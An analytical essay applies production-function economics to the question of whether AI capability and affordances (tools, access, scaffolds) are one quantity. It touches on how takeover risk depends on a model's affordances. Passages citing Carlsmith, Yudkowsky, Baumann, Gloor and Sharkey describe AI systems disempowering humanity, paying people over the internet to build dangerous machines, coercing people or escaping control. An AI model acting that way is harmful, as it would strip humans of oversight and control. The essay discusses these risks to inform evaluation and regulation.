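# Skill, Tools and Output: What the Economics of Worker Productivity Says About Treating AI Capability and Access as One Quantity

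## How economists relate a worker's output to skill, tools and organization

Worker productivity is the amount a worker produces in a given time. Economists attribute differences in productivity to the worker's skill, the worker's tools (which they usually count as capital), and how the firm organizes the work. These inputs act together, so working out how much each contributed takes theory as well as measurement. Researchers who test artificial intelligence now face a similar problem, because a language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, can do more with a web browser, a place to run code and several hours than it can when it only answers one typed question.

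Bricklaying shows how much a worker's surroundings can affect output. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) described how Frank Gilbreth, a building contractor, studied bricklayers' movements and cut them from eighteen per brick to five. Part of the saving came from equipment: an adjustable scaffold, packets that held the bricks, and a deep mortar box set at the right height and close enough to the bricks that a man could pick up a brick with one hand and a trowelful of mortar with the other. Gilbreth reported that on a factory wall twelve inches thick, the men averaged 350 bricks an hour each, compared with the usual 120 for such work in that part of the country.

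If a bricklayer lays 120 bricks an hour the old way and 350 on Gilbreth's site, his output has almost tripled. Whether his capability has too depends on whether we mean the capability of the man alone or of the man together with his equipment. If he went back to a site with an ordinary scaffold and a flat mortar board, much of the gain would presumably disappear, though he would keep whatever he had learned about working with both hands. Some writers treat skill and tools as a single quantity, some keep them apart, and others measure both and relate them through a function estimated from data.

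### The production function

A production function gives the output for each combination of inputs. If A is skill and T is tools, output is Y = F(A, T). The marginal product of tools is the extra output from slightly more tools with skill held fixed, and the marginal product of skill is the extra output from slightly more skill with tools held fixed. Each depends on both inputs. For example, the output gained from a better scaffold depends on how fast the worker using it could work without having to stoop.

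The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If a firm loses a little skill, the amount of tools it needs to keep output constant depends on the ratio of the marginal product of skill to that of tools. This ratio usually rises as skill becomes scarcer. The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of tools to skill that goes with a one percent change in the ratio of marginal products. An elasticity of zero means the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. An infinite elasticity means they are perfect substitutes, so the amount of tools needed to replace a unit of skill stays the same however scarce skill becomes. If the price of skill rises 10 percent relative to that of tools, a firm that minimizes its costs raises its tools per unit of skill by about 5 percent when the elasticity is 0.5, by 10 percent when it is 1, and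 by 21 percent when it is 2.

To put numbers on outputs one needs a particular function. The usual choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, which Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought into economics in 1961; *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) reconstructs their collaboration from archives. With equal weights on skill and tools it reads

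Y = (0.5 A^r + 0.5 T^r)^(1/r), with elasticity 1/(1 − r).

Setting r = −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5, and r = 0.5 gives an elasticity of 2. The formula is undefined at r = 0 because it would divide by zero, but as r approaches 0, output approaches the square root of A × T and the elasticity approaches 1. The "constant" in the name means the elasticity is the same at every combination of inputs. Economists assume this for convenience, and real jobs need not behave that way.

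In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) apply the function to an office that produces reports from software and analysts' hours. With ten units of each, it produces ten reports. Doubling the software's efficiency raises output to about 13.3 reports if the elasticity is 0.5, and to about 14.8 if it is 5. The software improves equally in both cases, but the analysts' unchanged hours limit output more when the elasticity is low.

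### Who gains more from better tools

The same function can compare a novice with skill 1 and an expert with skill 4, each working first with tools of 1 and then with tools of 4.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, poor tools (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert, poor tools (4, 1) | 1.6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Novice, good tools (1, 4) | 1.6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Expert, good tools (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
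| Novice's gain from good tools | 0.6 (60%) | 1 (100%) | 1.25 (125%) |
| Expert's gain from good tools | 2.4 (150%) | 2 (100%) | 1.75 (78%) |

The expert's absolute gain is larger than the novice's in every column. The expert's percentage gain is larger when the elasticity is below one, equal when it is one, and smaller when it is above one.

Economists use the word "complements" for both patterns, which causes a lot of confusion. In the weaker sense, two inputs are complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other. For the CES function above, the marginal product of tools is 0.5 (Y/T)^(1/elasticity). More skill raises Y, so it raises the marginal product of tools at any finite elasticity. If skill and tools were perfect substitutes (infinite elasticity), the novice and the expert would both gain exactly 1.5 from the good tools.

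The stronger sense requires an elasticity below one, so that the percentage gain in output from improving one input rises with the level of the other. Growiec and Muck call such inputs "gross complements", and Steele and Cruz call them complementary; "strong complements" is a plainer label. Starting from tools of 1, a one percent improvement in tools raises the novice's output by 0.5 percent in all three columns. It raises the expert's output by 0.8 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, by 0.5 percent at 1, and by 0.33 percent at 2.

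So "good tools complement skill" can be true in one sense and false in the other about the same workplace. In the right-hand column, good tools widen the gap in output between expert and novice from 1.25 units to 1.75, but lower the ratio of the expert's output to the novice's from 2.25 to 1.78. An employer who pays by the piece would see a wider gap in wages, while an economist who studies ratios would report that inequality had fallen. Economists would have to measure real work to learn which column comes closest to it, and the answer may well differ from task to task.

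Skill has no natural unit, but comparing percentage gains requires only the four outputs. The expert gains more in percentage terms whenever the expert's output with good tools multiplied by the novice's output with poor tools is larger than the expert's output with poor tools multiplied by the novice's output with good tools. In the table, the first product is always 4, and the second is 2.56, 4 or about 5.06. The method requires an output for which ratios are meaningful, such as a number of bricks. An exam score capped at 100 may not qualify, since a candidate who already scores 90 cannot double it.

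### Organization as a third input

Gilbreth changed much more than the equipment. The foremen taught the new motions, and the firm dropped the men who did not benefit from the teaching. Those who became proficient got a substantial raise, and each man was told at frequent intervals how many bricks he had laid. The figure of 350 bricks is therefore an average for selected and trained men, while the 120 figure is for other men working in the old way. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the scaffold. It also rests on Gilbreth's own report of his method, which Taylor was keen to promote.

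Taylor credited management as well as the equipment. He argued that a lone bricklayer could not have sped up by adopting all of Gilbreth's improvements, because several men work in a row and the walls of a building must rise together, so a fast man has to wait for his neighbors. The bricklayer also could not order the laborers who supplied him to prepare bricks and mortar differently. Only management could do that, by setting common methods and seeing that everyone kept to them.

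Organizational capital is economists' term for the routines, training and division of work that make tools productive. It can enter as a multiplier on the whole function, so that better organization raises every worker's output by the same percentage. The bricklayers' wall suggests that poor organization limits output more severely. If organization enters the CES function as a third term O, with a weight of one third on each input and an elasticity of 0.5, then an expert with good tools (A = 4, T = 4) produces 4 under good organization (O = 4) but only 2 under poor organization (O = 1).

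How much each input matters also depends on the job. Taylor's other example was a factory where more than a hundred women inspected steel balls for bicycle bearings, rolling them over the back of the hand under a strong light and picking out the defective ones with a magnet. Taylor thought the selection of workers mattered most there, and the firm kept only inspectors with unusually quick perception. It also shortened the working day in steps from ten and a half hours to eight and a half, and output rose with each step. Taylor did not attribute the improvement to the light or the magnet.

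Training is hard to classify as either skill or organization. It resembles organization because the firm provides it, but a bricklayer who has learned to use both hands keeps that habit when he changes employers. A workable rule is to count whatever moves with the worker as skill.

### The same terms applied to AI

Most of labor economics treats AI as a tool, as in the example of the office and its reports. To ask how capable an AI system is, the model has to be treated as the worker instead. Its capability is then the ability it keeps when its tools change. Its affordances are the tools, permissions, data, money, connections and time that people give it to act with. Much of this reaches the model through a scaffold (also called a harness), the program around a language model that supplies its tools, prompts and retries. A scaffold is partly equipment and partly organization, since it may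 also divide a task among several copies of the model and have one copy check another's work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observed that the capabilities and risks of powerful systems come increasingly from scaffolding and computing power as well as from the underlying models.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, draw a similar distinction in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They use "absolute capabilities" for everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, and "contextual capabilities" for what it can do right now with the affordances it has. A model that could browse the web but has no internet connection has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual one. In everyday speech, people reasonably say both that such a model "can" browse and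 that it "can't".

Prompts raise a difficulty similar to the one about training. Sharkey and colleagues count a scaffolding program among a model's affordances, but they hold that the prompts inside it shape the system's capabilities, because a model can learn a skill from instructions in its prompt. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, lists the ability to use tools under model capabilities and access to tools under affordances. It also counts the number of users and the degree of human oversight as affordances. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that providers must examine these sources of risk in addition to the model's capabilities.

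This matters because a developer may test a model with few tools and customers may then use it with many. Suppose the novice and expert in the column for an elasticity of 0.5 are a weak and a strong model. They produce 1 and 1.6 with poor tools, and 1.6 and 4 with good tools. A developer who tested them only with poor tools would underestimate what both can do with good ones, and the strong model by far more. The AI Office therefore expects developers to evaluate a model with scaffolding and tool access equivalent to what it will have in expected use. In ordinary cases an underestimate does limited harm, because somebody notices the problem and takes the tool away.

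But some failures might leave nobody able to do so. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines the common worry that people must get alignment (roughly, giving AI systems motives that do not lead them to seize power) right the first time it counts. The essay takes this to mean the first point at which an AI system, or a set of them, could disempower humanity if it tried. From then on, safety depends on what the system chooses to do. Carlsmith grants that people can learn a great deal from smaller failures beforehand, and that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with the moon landing, by practicing under conditions close enough to the real ones. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains that such practice is difficult for alignment because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to take control to see whether it declines.

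Whether a system has reached that point depends on its affordances as well as its capability. Carlsmith quotes a list by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that includes a system clever enough to build a molecular-scale machine and explicitly authorized to build it. Another system on the list lacks that authorization but is clever enough to get onto the internet and pay a person to assemble the ingredients. Carlsmith expects many near-term safety arguments to rest on the claim that a model could not do some dangerous thing even if it tried, and he points out that relying on such a claim is itself a critical try. Such a claim holds for a particular model with particular affordances, so a developer who adds a tool has to establish it again.

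## The view that skill and tools make one quantity

One old view is that we can't say how many of the 350 bricks that Gilbreth's men laid in an hour came from their skill and how many from their equipment, because the men needed both to lay any. On this view, we should treat a man and his equipment as one unit with one level of ability.

### Mill's scissors

John Stuart Mill (1848), in *The Principles of Political Economy*, made this reply about labor and nature rather than skill and tools. He argued that if two conditions are equally necessary for an effect, it is meaningless to say that one produced so much of it and the other so much. One might as well ask "which half of a pair of scissors has most to do" in cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty. He therefore thought it was confused to ask, as some writers had, whether nature helps labor more in one industry than in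 another. The eighteenth-century French *Économistes*, now better known as the Physiocrats, had held that it helps more in farming than in manufacturing.

Mill led up to this with the history of milling. People first pounded corn between two stones, then turned one stone with a handle, and later let wind or falling water turn it. Wind and water took over work that people had done, but nature also contributes to work done "by hand". When a weaver makes cloth with a spindle and a shuttle, the cloth holds together because the fibers cling to one another, and the weaver only puts them in the right places. Mill thought that in all physical work people only move things, and the properties of matter do the rest. Even if a job needs very little labor, the result is as much the product of labor as of nature when the job can't be done without that labor.

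Mill also explained why the mistake is easy to make. Farmers pay rent for land and manufacturers pay nothing for air, so land seemed to contribute more to production. Mill answered that land has a price only because its supply is limited, and that people would pay for air and heat too if somebody could corner a scarce supply. By the same reasoning, a tool may be expensive or a skill highly paid only because it is scarce.

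The argument also applies to skill and tools wherever a job needs both. Laying 350 bricks an hour, for example, takes both a trowel and a bricklayer skilled enough to use it.

### Minds that include their tools

Philosophers and psychologists have made a similar case about thinking. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, then so did Otto before he opened the notebook. On this view, taking the notebook away would damage Otto's mind, and measuring his ability without it would be odd, much like measuring Inga's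 ability without her memory.

Clark and Chalmers applied this argument only to some tools. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there, but a borrowed map would not. The notebook also counts as skill if we define skill as whatever moves with the worker. So the argument counts some tools as skill but still leaves a distinction between the two, and a web browser that a language model has in one deployment and lacks in the next would still be a tool.

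The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins went further in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation teams on US Navy ships. Near land, two sailors, one on each side of the bridge, sight landmarks and report the bearings by telephone. Another sailor writes them in a log, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. The ship's position is where the lines cross. No one on the team works out the position alone, and much of the knowledge needed is in the chart and the instruments. Hutchins concluded that the team and its equipment have cognitive abilities of their own, which can differ from those of any member.

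The same book describes a ship that lost power as it was entering harbor, and its gyrocompass, which the team relied on for true bearings, stopped working. The sailors had to correct each bearing by hand, and they struggled for a while before settling into a new way of sharing the arithmetic. Because the team lost a tool but kept the same people, an observer could see how much the tool had contributed. The episode also supports Hutchins, because the team eventually recovered by dividing the work differently, which a list of individual skills and instruments would have missed.

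In "Cognitive Artifacts" (1991), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted two views of a tool, which he illustrated with a checklist. The system view considers the person and the list together, and the pair is more able because a person with a list remembers more than a person without one. In the personal view, that of the individual using the list, memory is no better than before, but the task has changed. Instead of remembering every item, the person has to write the list, remember to consult it, and read it correctly.

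This complicates any attempt to measure skill separately. A forgetful person who consults lists carefully may do better with them than someone with an excellent memory who consults them carelessly, so a memory test taken without lists could rank the two in the wrong order for work done with lists. The same may be true of a language model that is poor at mental arithmetic but good at deciding when to call a calculator. If each new tool requires a different skill, workers may have no single ability that carries over from one set of tools to the next. Whether such an ability exists is an empirical question that Norman's distinction does not settle.

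### Chollet, and Narayanan and Kapoor

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the dominant vision of AI wrongly treats intelligence as autonomous rather than "social and relational". As a result, the paper argues, the field optimizes for how well machines replicate people and neglects how much they add to a larger system. This is a case for measuring joint output. But measuring how much a machine adds requires comparing the system with and without it, which treats the machine as a separate input.

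In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras deep learning software, had applied a similar idea to the future of AI. He argued against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. In his summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that a brain is one piece of a broader system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilization. He wrote that "we are our tools" and that our brains are "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", which has been improving itself for a long time.

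Some of the essay's evidence, reprinted by the AI news site Mind Matters (2018), is that billions of people have lived and none of them has designed an intelligence. This is decent evidence that one human brain in one lifetime is not enough to do it. It is much weaker evidence about what a far abler mind could do with the same civilization around it, since human brains are all fairly alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a reply published by MIRI (2017), compared humans with chimpanzees instead.

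Chollet also held that our environment, not our brain, is currently the bottleneck to our intelligence. In terms of marginal products, this means that a better environment would add a lot and a better brain rather little. Making that comparison requires varying the two separately, at least in thought, so his argument depends on two quantities even though he describes brain and civilization as one system.

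In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) shift the discussion from intelligence to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that technology is what has increased humanity's power, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. In a summary of the essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they speak of "unpacking intelligence into distinct underlying concepts, capability and power", so they still treat capability as a separate concept. They object that people focus on it instead of on the joint result.

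Whether skill and tools count as one quantity affects how AI and people compare at forecasting. In a dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for accurate forecasts, so there is little reason to think people have come close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they reject a biological conception of ability. Nobody thinks a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. They say human intelligence is special because people master tools, which now include AI, so better AI often raises human ability too. The reply is fair, but it means that "human ability" changes as tools do, so a contest between AI and people has no meaning until somebody specifies which tools the people may use.

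Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in the guide that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In the constant-elasticity function, whether such a limit exists depends on the elasticity. With tools fixed at 1, output can never rise above 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, however much skill increases, but it has no ceiling at an elasticity of 2. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect assuming that capability and the things outside the system are strong complements, and that the outside things do not change.

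The second part of the bet is open to challenge. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith accepts that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, such as countries and corporations, rather than unaided individuals. But non-human agents can also form groups and make technology, and Carlsmith thinks this is a large part of what would make advanced AI formidable. If a system can raise its own tools from 1 to 4, the ceiling rises from 2 to 8.

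Outside inputs include authority and trust as well as technology. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes power mostly to the authority and trust that get many people to collaborate. On this account, Donald Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and depends little on how well his brain would perform in isolation. Authority of this kind would count as an affordance if people gave it to an AI system. It might be harder for an AI system to create such authority than to write a piece of software, although the post's example does not test that.

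The position has since changed somewhat. The 2025 guide described the field as "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that automates AI research, and explained that it said little about the prospect because outside bottlenecks would remain anyway. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a research organization called STABL, takes the prospect seriously enough to make measuring it the first item on the research agenda. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. This is a smaller change, since the guide had already said that impacts would be gradual even if capabilities advanced rapidly.

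Kapoor and colleagues still believe that the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace of AI's effects, but they now put more weight on easing the bottlenecks. In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others answer that clinical trials take years however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but regard this as only the start of the analysis, because computer simulation or regulatory reform might speed up testing. None of the four theses that open the essay depends on redefining intelligence as power. They concern both what AI can do and what institutions let it accomplish, each of which can change, so the 2026 position is harder to classify as a one-quantity view than the 2025 one.

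The research plan separates the two as well. STABL's evaluation project gives AI agents long, open-ended tasks, and in its first results on AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat the tests with better models and better scaffolds. If both improve at once and the next papers are good, the project will need to test the new models in the old scaffolds, or the old models in the new ones, to learn which improvement was responsible.

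### Marginal effects survive the argument

Mill would surely have objected to the claim that organizational change matters "more than" capability if it means that organizations produce a larger part of the result. But his argument doesn't apply if the claim means that a little more organizational change would affect the result more than a little more capability would.

His own arithmetic shows why. Five times six is thirty. Raising the five by one adds six to the product, and raising the six by one adds five. Both effects are definite, even though neither number produced any particular part of the thirty. But they cannot serve as shares of the product, because five units that add six each account for all thirty, and six units that add five each account for all thirty again, which makes sixty in total.

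In the scissors example, suppose a workshop has ten left halves and eight right halves, enough for eight pairs. One more right half would make a ninth pair, but another left half would add nothing. The owner therefore knows to order right halves, even though it is still meaningless to ask which half does more of the cutting. The elasticity of substitution is zero for scissors and one for multiplication, so Mill's two illustrations have different implications for what an employer should buy.

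Mill's premise that both conditions are necessary for any effect at all can also fail. At an elasticity of 2, a worker with skill 4 and no tools still produces 1 unit, tools of 4 with no skill also produce 1, and the two together produce 4. One could credit each input with the unit it makes alone, and Mill's argument would then apply only to the other 2 units. If skill and tools were perfect substitutes, each would add 2 whether or not the other was present, so the total would have a natural division. When the amount one input adds depends on the other, somebody has to choose a rule for dividing what they make together.

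### Rules for dividing the output

One such rule pays every unit of an input its marginal product. If doubling both inputs doubles output, as in the constant-elasticity function with equal weights, these payments add up to the whole output. With an elasticity of 0.5, an expert with skill 4 and tools of 1 produces 1.6. The rule assigns 1.28 to the tools and 0.32 to the skill, so the tools get 80 percent. If the same expert has tools of 4, output rises to 4, but the tools get only half. Their share was larger when they were scarce, which is what Mill said about the rent of land. The rule describes what each input would earn in a competitive market, so the 80 percent doesn't measure how much of the work the tools did.

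In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another rule, for dividing the winnings of a group whose members cooperate. Each input's share is the rise in output when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs. With a pair of scissors, whichever blade is added second gets credit for all the cutting, so on average each blade gets half. The shares always add up to the total gain, inputs with interchangeable roles get equal shares, and an input that never adds anything gets nothing. Shapley proved that no other rule has these properties and also makes an input's share in two combined problems equal the sum of its shares in each. That is a good reason to use it when people have to split a bonus and want a procedure they can all accept beforehand.

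The credit that Shapley's rule gives to skill and tools depends on the starting point, so it does not reveal a hidden fact about who did what. Suppose output is skill times tools, with skill now at 5 and tools at 6. If both started at 1, output has risen from 1 to 30, and the rule credits skill with 14 of the extra 29 units and tools with 15. If skill started at 4 and tools at 5, output has risen from 20 to 30, and the rule credits skill with 5.5 units and tools with 4.5. The final output is the same in both cases, but tools get more credit in the first and skill gets more in the second. Anyone using the rule therefore has to choose whether "without the tool" means with an old scaffold or with no scaffold at all.

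The averaging also loses information. In the earlier example of the novice and the expert, each worker's gain from better tools depended on the elasticity, but the Shapley share of the tools, which is the average of the two gains, is 1.5 at all three elasticities. An employer deciding whom to give the better tools would want to know the separate gains. The employer can calculate them directly from the output for each of the four combinations of skill and tools, which is already needed to calculate the Shapley share.

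Mill was right that when skill and tools work jointly, there is no fact about how many of the 350 bricks are due to the man. Measurement is a separate problem, because different combinations of skill and tools can produce the same output. At an elasticity of 0.5, the strong model with poor tools produces the same amount as the weak model with good ones. A developer who records only that output cannot tell that good tools would more than double what the strong model produces.

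## The view that skill belongs to the worker and tools are separate

Employers have reason to distinguish skill from tools because a worker who quits takes the skill and leaves the tools behind. A firm can own, sell or borrow against a lathe, but it can only hire the machinist. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the American economists Jacob Mincer and Gary Becker built a theory of pay around this difference. They treated skill as "human capital", a stock that people build up by spending time and money on schooling and training, and that raises their earnings for years afterward.

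### General and specific skill

In *Schooling, Experience, and Earnings* (1974), Mincer related the logarithm of a man's earnings to his years of schooling and work experience. Using census data on the 1959 earnings of white American men outside farming, he found that an extra year of schooling went with about 11 percent higher earnings. The first year of experience added about 8 percent, and the gain from each further year shrank until it reached zero after about 34 years. Mincer's equation has no term for tools. If men with more schooling also worked with better equipment, some of the 11 percent was due to the equipment, and we can't work out how much from the equation.

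In *Human Capital* (1964), Becker argued that workers pay for general training, such as learning to read a technical drawing, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. This training raises their output at many firms, so if one firm paid for it, another could hire the worker away at a higher wage. Specific training, such as learning one firm's filing system, raises output more at the firm that provides it. A worker who paid for all of it would lose the money if the firm fired him, and a firm that paid for all of it would lose out if he quit, so Becker expected them to share the cost.

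Specific skill partly supports the view that skill and tools are one quantity. A clerk who quits still knows the old filing system, so that knowledge is skill if we count whatever moves with the worker. But it no longer produces anything, because the files are still at the old firm. General skill depends on its surroundings too. Typing is general because nearly all keyboards have the same layout. If every firm used its own layout, typing would be a specific skill, even with no change in the typist.

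The economist Edward Lazear went further in 2009 and proposed that no single skill has to be specific to a firm, because firms may need general skills in different proportions. His example was a small company that sells tax software and needs people who know both tax law and the programming language Java. Suppose Ann scores 9 in tax and 3 in programming, Ben scores 5 and 6, and a worker's output is a weighted average of the two scores. At a firm that puts 75 percent of the weight on tax, Ann produces 7.5 and Ben 5.25. At a firm that puts 75 percent on programming, Ann produces 4.5 and Ben 5.75. Which of them produces more depends on the firm, even though their skills don't change when they move.

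A language model's weights, the numbers its developer sets by training it, are the closest thing it has to human capital. They stay the same when a customer connects the model to different software. A model that can read the instructions for an unfamiliar program and work out how to use it has something like general skill. If its developer has trained it on one company's internal tools, some of its skill is specific to that company.

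### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

The view that skill and tools are separate is most useful if some minds do well almost anywhere. François Chollet denied in a 2017 essay that general intelligence exists, arguing that each mind is specialized for being the kind of creature it is, such as an octopus or a human. In a reply that MIRI published the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky conceded that every mind needs an environment to solve problems, and said he knew of no major technical writer, himself included, who claimed otherwise. They disagreed about how wide a range of environments one mind can handle.

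Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world isn't a random sample of possible problems, and illustrated this with ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another, Laplace's rule, starts at one half and learns. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

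(M + 1)/(M + N + 2),

which is about 0.67 after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin really does land heads 73 percent of the time, the fixed method is right from the first flip, and Laplace's rule takes a couple of hundred flips to match it. If the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, the fixed method stays wrong forever. A person can do something that neither method can, which is to notice that the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would just settle on one third.

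In Becker's terms, the fixed method is a specific skill and Laplace's rule is a more general one. None of these methods can beat 50-50 on a fair coin, so generality here means doing well in many environments that have some pattern. Yudkowsky's other example was that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. This is slightly awkward evidence for separating minds from tools, because the astronauts needed a great deal of equipment, but humans designed that equipment for a place where no human had ever lived.

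Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go. Human masters learn Go from a huge stock of recorded games and from stronger players, and nobody could rediscover all that knowledge alone and then beat professionals. DeepMind first trained the original AlphaGo on records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and within three days it was far better than any human.

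So AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go well without stored human knowledge, but it still relied on tools. It played about 4.9 million games in those three days on specialized chips, and its simulated games followed exactly the same rules as real ones. In effect, computing power and a perfect simulator replaced the library of games. Medical researchers have no simulator that good and often have to wait to see whether patients recover. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to do science, since human civilization also taught itself, by "a certain sort of self-play". It did, but that took thousands of years, and we can't infer from the Go result how much of that time a better mind would save.

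Yudkowsky was more persuasive on a narrower point. Chollet had argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to use its arms. Yudkowsky replied that needing some experience is different from needing a lot, and that a three-day delay would hardly matter. Even if a mind depends on its surroundings, we still have to ask how quickly it could adapt to new ones.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's claim that the environment, not the brain, is the bottleneck by treating brains and computers as separate inputs. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that progress might then be 50 times faster. He thought that computers a thousand times as fast, with the same human brains, would probably speed it up by a factor of 5 at most. Both numbers are guesses, but they address the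 right question, which is how much output rises when one input improves and the other doesn't.

Toward the end of the reply, Yudkowsky more or less gave up on the word "intelligence". He wrote that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that anyone who dislikes calling this an intelligence gap can call it something else.

### The lion and the human

*Tool use and intelligence*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, records a conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor that began with the claim that intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions. Baumann thought this was confused. He argued that our advantage comes from weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop, and that a lone human without technology doesn't rule the Earth any more than a lion does.

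Gloor pointed out that early humans drove large animals to extinction on several continents, well before modern technology. He then distinguished between intelligence as differences in innate cognitive algorithms and intelligence as what those differences amount to after a lifetime of learning and becoming proficient with tools. Cultural evolution increased intelligence in the second sense through farming, printing and better nutrition, but a lion could not have used any of these. Gloor argued that an animal above some threshold of innate ability can reap all the benefits of culture, and he placed humans above that threshold and lions and chimpanzees below it.

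Baumann proposed reserving "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability and using "power" for the ability to achieve goals. He didn't accept that the threshold had much to do with lions. Billions of people, past and present, have made tools and passed on knowledge for other humans to use, and nobody has done this for lions, so the lion "just got unlucky". Gloor asked whether there was a possible world full of lion-tailored tools in which lions made our lives miserable. Baumann said yes, or at least one with chimpanzees or elephants in charge, though he meant only that it was physically possible. When Gloor asked what a tool tailored to inferior cognitive ability would be, Baumann agreed that this was a fair point.

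Part of this can be tested by giving an ape a human upbringing. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son Donald, and for nine months they treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua was ahead at first in some respects, such as responding to spoken requests, but never learned to say a word. This fits Gloor's prediction that chimpanzees would not get very far even in a society that did its best to educate them. It doesn't refute Baumann, since a human household is full of things designed for humans.

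Baumann thought the disagreement was mostly about words. Both sides agreed that intelligence and power go together in our present environment, and that a smarter-than-human AI could dominate only if it had access to humanity's tools and knowledge. Baumann thought an AI was likely to have access to facts on Wikipedia, but less likely to have access to unwritten knowledge or tools that require a body. He still gave a "decent probability" to an AI dominating, perhaps by coercing people into doing what it could not. He was more skeptical of a single measure of intelligence, and expected machines to overtake people in one domain after another.

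They did differ on one point that matters for measurement. Gloor thought that tools amplify differences in intelligence. A superintelligence in the Stone Age would probably run out of electricity before it achieved anything, while one today could do far more. In an addendum, he wrote that small increases in general intelligence brought bigger returns as environments became more culturally developed.

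"Returns from small increases" in intelligence are its marginal product, so Gloor is claiming that this marginal product rises with tools, which makes intelligence and tools complements. In the constant-elasticity function, this holds at every finite elasticity, as it did for the novice and the expert.

Gloor also wrote that tools amplify how far one can get by being more intelligent than the competition. Suppose the novice and the expert compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of their combined output. If both get the better tools, the expert's chance rises from 62 to 71 percent when the elasticity is 0.5, stays at 67 percent when it is 1, and falls from 69 to 64 percent when it is 2. In this kind of contest, giving everyone better tools favors the smarter side only if intelligence and tools are strong complements.

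Gloor gave an example that counts against his own argument: he thought the best poker players' edge over average ones had shrunk, even though software for improving one's game had become much better. He attributed this partly to poker being a narrow game that people have nearly solved, unlike gaining influence in the world. That may be right, but then the amplification depends on the activity. His conclusion that a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as technology advances therefore needs evidence about the activities a takeover would involve.

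### Rules that list affordances separately

Many people who write rules and auditing standards for AI treat a model's capability as separate from its affordances. A developer changes capability mainly by training the model, but somebody can change its affordances afterward in a few minutes, so it helps to have a word for each.

In 2023, before most such rules existed, Sharkey and colleagues defined available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has. They called affordances and absolute capabilities "orthogonal", meaning that either can increase while the other stays the same. They recommended more auditing when either increases. They expected high levels of the two to occur together, because a very capable system is a more attractive target for theft and is better at escaping.

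The line between skill and tools sometimes falls in an unexpected place. Sharkey and colleagues count a retrieval database, a collection of documents that a model searches as it answers, as part of the AI system, so on their account changing the documents can change the system's absolute capabilities. A human researcher's library would normally count as a tool, although Clark and Chalmers might well have treated the database like Otto's notebook, as part of the mind that uses it.

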